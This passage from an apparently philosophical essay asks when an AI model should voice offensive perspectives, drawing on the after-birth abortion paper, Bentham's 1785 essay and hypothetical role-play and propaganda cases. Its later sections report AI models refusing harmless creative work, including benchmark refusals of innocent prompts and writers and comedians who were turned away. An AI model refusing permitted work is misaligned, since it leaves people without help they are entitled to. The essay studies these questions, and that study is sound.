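5. So killing a newborn should be permissible wherever abortion would be, even when the child is healthy.

They considered adoption as an alternative but argued that giving up a child may distress some mothers more than its death would. They set no age at which the killing would stop being permissible, and they thought early abortion was the better option.

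Newspapers and websites picked up the abstract, and the authors received death threats. Eight days after the paper appeared, they replied in *An open letter from Giubilini and Minerva* (2012) that they had written it for fellow bioethicists who knew the debate. They called the paper "a pure exercise of logic" and said they had never meant that the practice should become legal, though they admitted that this was "not made clear enough in the paper". They added that they could not control how the message spread.

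The letter describes an exercise in supposing, but the paper defended its premises as true and concluded that "there are no reasons for banning after-birth abortions". Readers therefore had some reason to take it as a claim about actual babies and actual law. *First comes the theory, then the practice*, an article from C-Fam, a group that campaigns against abortion, called the authors "at least complicit in the murders others might perpetrate". The article offers no evidence that anybody would act on the paper, which that charge requires. But it fairly objects that a recommendation in academic wording is still a recommendation.

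In Practical Ethics' *Liberals Are Disgusting*, the journal's editor, Julian Savulescu, defended publishing the paper. He wrote that the arguments were largely old and that the journal's goal was not "to present the Truth or promote some one moral view", and he invited replies. According to First Things' *infanticide a symposium* (2013), the journal later gave a whole issue to the subject, with contributors on several sides. One contributor, Regina Rini, argued in *Of course the baby should live* (2013) that the original paper had confused two arguments, only one of which relied on fetuses and newborns having the same moral status.

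If a student wants the case for a seminar, the model should write it as a conditional and put the condition in the first sentence: "If only a being that can value its own life has a right to life, then…" Anyone who copies the opening then copies the supposition too. The students can challenge the premises, starting from Rini's reply.

A harm rule reaches the same verdict only if it leaves out some real harms. Nobody in the seminar is likely to kill a baby. In 2012, people who hated the paper threatened its authors, but if a model treated such threats as a reason to refuse, people could stop any argument by making enough of them. The model should still consider the feelings of a student whose brother has Down's syndrome, which the paper discusses at length. Framing the argument as a conditional won't make it hypothetical for that student, and a considerate teacher would tell the class beforehand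 what they are going to read.

Suppose a thirteen-year-old studying the Spanish Inquisition asks the model to play an inquisitor and interrogate her as a suspected heretic. She can explain that it is a game, but after forty minutes of personal accusations she may no longer feel that it is one, and nobody else is in the room to stop it. The model should refuse to play the inquisitor and offer instead to write a short scene between an inquisitor and an invented prisoner, which has an ending and doesn't direct contempt at her.

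The reason for refusing is not that persecution is an unsuitable subject for her age, since pupils of thirteen read Anne Frank's diary and school drama groups perform *The Crucible*. A harm rule reaches the same refusal faster because it can start from her age without considering frames. Both approaches depend on the model knowing that she is thirteen, which it often will not.

A user asks for a complete newspaper column that describes a real minority as vermin to be cleared from the city, and says it is for a novel. The user may be telling the truth. Bram Stoker put newspaper cuttings into *Dracula*, and a novel about a pogrom might well need such a column. But the finished text would contain no trace of the novel, so anyone could immediately publish it as a real column.

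The model should refuse to write the free-standing column and offer to write the scene in which it appears. For example, a baker reads a few phrases aloud over breakfast, his wife takes the paper from him, and their lodger, who belongs to the minority, goes upstairs to pack. The scene gives the novelist the column's cruelty and its effect on the characters, but gives very little to someone who only wanted propaganda. A harm rule also leads to a refusal, but to apply it the model has to guess how likely the user is to be lying. If the model asks whether the column would work outside its fictional frame, it can examine the text instead, and the question also suggests writing the scene as an alternative.

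Suppose a divorced man sets up a companion persona who is funny, loyal and always on his side. In the first week, she agrees that his former wife was unfair about the house. By the sixth, she says unprompted that women like that ruin everyone they meet. He never resists, because he enjoys hearing it. Developers therefore can't rely on resistance as a warning in this case, and they would be wrong to take his silence as proof that he still treats her views as fiction.

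The questions about the listener, the real world and the missing reply do reveal a risk. The model should keep the persona but stop agreeing with him, which a loyal friend could do by remarking that she has only heard his side. It should start in the second week, while such a remark is still in character. If he begins to talk about going to the house, the model should step out of the role. A model that applied a harm rule to one message at a time would probably allow every message, since none of them does much damage alone. The model would have to estimate the effect of the whole six weeks. Yu and colleagues give some reason to do so, because they treat counselling as a high-risk setting where drift in a model's moral judgement could lead to biased or harmful answers.

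In 1785, when Jeremy Bentham wrote *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), England punished sex between men with hanging. The essay, which stayed unpublished for almost two centuries, is the first known argument for reforming the law on homosexuality in England. Suppose Bentham had asked a model trained on the opinions of his time to help him make the case. Nearly every reader would have recoiled. Bentham meant what he wrote, so there was no frame to strengthen. Under the original four-step argument, the model would have had to qualify or refuse.

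Bentham's method was close to a harm rule. He asked who suffers when both partners are willing, and found no pain to either and no alarm to anyone else. He then went through the harms that others had alleged. Montesquieu thought the practice weakened men, so Bentham pointed to the soldiers of Greece and Rome. Voltaire feared for the population, and Bentham answered that if this were a reason to burn men alive, monks "ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire". (Much of his ancient evidence concerned men and boys, which modern readers condemn because a child cannot give meaningful consent. A model asked for his argument today should confine it to adults.)

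He also allowed that the pain of disgust people feel at the thought of an act counts as a harm, but if it were enough to justify punishment, "one should never know where to stop". By that reasoning, he argued, Protestants could not object to the Spanish burning Moors. He thought that people were too inclined "to confound physical impurity with moral", which fits the later finding that people who are easily disgusted show more imaginative resistance.

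A harm rule would not necessarily have stopped a model trained in 1785 from rejecting Bentham's essay, because the model would have taken its estimates of harm from Montesquieu and Voltaire. But Bentham could check those estimates, unlike a recoil, because they were claims about soldiers and birth rates. This case counts heavily against using resistance as evidence about the view itself, which is why the repaired argument requires a separate reason not to recommend the view. Under that argument, the model could have helped Bentham if it could follow his reasoning beyond what was in its training data.

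### What a preface, a reply or an interruption costs

The simplest place for a model to qualify a perspective is in a preface. One line giving the speaker and date does little damage to a diary or a debate speech, and a caveat seems to work better before a message than after it. But a preface is also the easiest qualification to remove, and it can ruin irony. Few readers would remember Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* if it had begun by stating that Swift opposed eating children.

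A closing reply may have a longer-lasting effect than a warning. It does little harm to a debate, where an opponent would speak anyway, but it seriously weakens fiction. One of the writers in *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) complained that "every story ends with a moralizing conclusion", which could read as trite. A closing reply also works only if readers reach it. The open letter from Giubilini and Minerva was a kind of closing reply, but the abstract had already spread without it.

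Stepping outside the role interrupts the work completely, so it suits role-play in which something real has come up. It is the only one of the three forms that can answer a user who has stopped playing. It probably works better the less often the model uses it. If a companion drops her character every ten minutes to remind the user that she is software, he will learn to skip the reminders, even an important one.

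Bentham instead put his qualifications inside the argument, calling the acts "abominations" and the desire "this miserable taste" while arguing that there was no reason to punish either. These remarks are harder to cut than a preface. They would have reassured some readers in 1785, but today they make a humane essay unpleasant to read, and a hostile reader can quote them without the argument. A model that makes a villain condemn his own views misrepresents him, as the app with the repentant Himmler did. It is safer to build the frame into the text by giving the speaker a period, a place and an interest in the outcome, none of which requires him to doubt himself.

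Writers lose the most when a model refuses, and developers have long known this. A participant in *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022) described good writing as "transgressive" and wanted the same from a writing partner, but the company behind the model had tuned it to be a safe conversation partner. Comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) could not get help with dark or offensive jokes. Several objected that the model was editing for them before they had a draft. One explained, "A writer is going to moderate themselves." That is a good argument about drafts, since nobody else will see most of them, but it does not cover the op-ed, where the danger comes from a user who doesn't intend to moderate anything.

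Models still refuse harmless work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests models on designing interactive stories, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejected four innocent creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and did so again on several retries. OpenAI's GPT image 2 would not draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. These refusals are filtering errors rather than considered judgements about a perspective, and better questions about frames would not prevent them if a filter stops the request first.

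When a model does refuse, its wording and timing matter. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Qin, Fan and colleagues had a chatbot turn down requests from 22 creative writers, such as one for story outlines. Most wanted both an explanation and something else to try. Some found an explanation of why the request was inappropriate "scolding", while others thought it caring. One writer thought people might "give up easier" if a refusal came while their ideas were still unclear. The refused requests were all innocuous and the writers knew they were in a study, so a writer whose villain a model has just rejected may be less patient. Still, the results suggest offering the breakfast scene in the same message that declines the op-ed.

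### Three objections to the whole approach

Green's theory is that communities use resistance to keep certain positions out of discussion, which suggests that any guide based on resistance will favour received morality. The repaired argument avoids the crudest form of this bias because it treats resistance only as evidence about a frame, not as evidence that a view is wrong. But the model still needs an independent reason not to recommend the view, and it gets its reasons from training on what people now believe. A model trained on what people believed in 1785 would have given what seemed to be excellent reasons against Bentham.

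Developers could require that the independent reason include who gets hurt and how, as Bentham's did, so that others can dispute it. A model could also be most willing to voice an unpopular view when its author argues for it openly and invites an answer. These precautions don't guarantee that a model will recognise a future thinker like Bentham, but they make it less likely that it will refuse to voice such a thinker's views because of disgust alone.

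The six questions and a harm rule give the same verdict in most of the seven cases. Where they differ on a detail, such as the pupils who have to listen to racial abuse, the harm rule is usually better. Someone who already uses a harm rule may therefore object that the questions add nothing, but they are more accurately treated as a way of estimating harm than as an alternative to the harm rule. For example, a model that checks whether the op-ed would work outside the novel is estimating how likely it is to hurt someone.

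They are useful for two reasons. They point to features of a text that the model can change, so they often lead it to repair the text where an estimate of harm alone would lead it to refuse. They also cover a wrong that may cause no measurable harm, as when a model passes off an assigned opinion as its own. A rule based only on expected harm would allow this if the opinion is correct and does the user good.

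The last objection is that a model has no sentiments to consult. Franzén traces resistance to the feelings readers bring to a story. Niall Connolly, whose 2022 account is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that readers use their own feelings as props in the game of make-believe, so a reader's horror at killing girls gets in the way of pretending that it is right. Whether a model has anything comparable is an open question. Even if it does, its reactions would be a poor guide. Shaw and colleagues conclude from their experiments with irrelevant texts that models may lack stable values and that their judgements depend heavily on the situation. A model that relied on its own aversion could refuse to voice the planter in one conversation and agree in another, only because somebody had mentioned a bad smell in the first.

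The argument depends on how an audience will react, not on what the model feels, and people often predict reactions they don't share. A children's editor who finds talking rabbits tedious can still tell which page will frighten a four-year-old. Models can make such predictions too, but they learned from the same texts that taught many readers to laugh at Hippolytos's trick, so they may overlook what those readers overlook. Shaw and colleagues place the moral responsibility with the developers, who shape the situations in which people use these systems. Before thousands of people talk to a planter or a companion, a developer can show drafts to a smaller group that includes people the character despises, which the model cannot do in the middle of a conversation.
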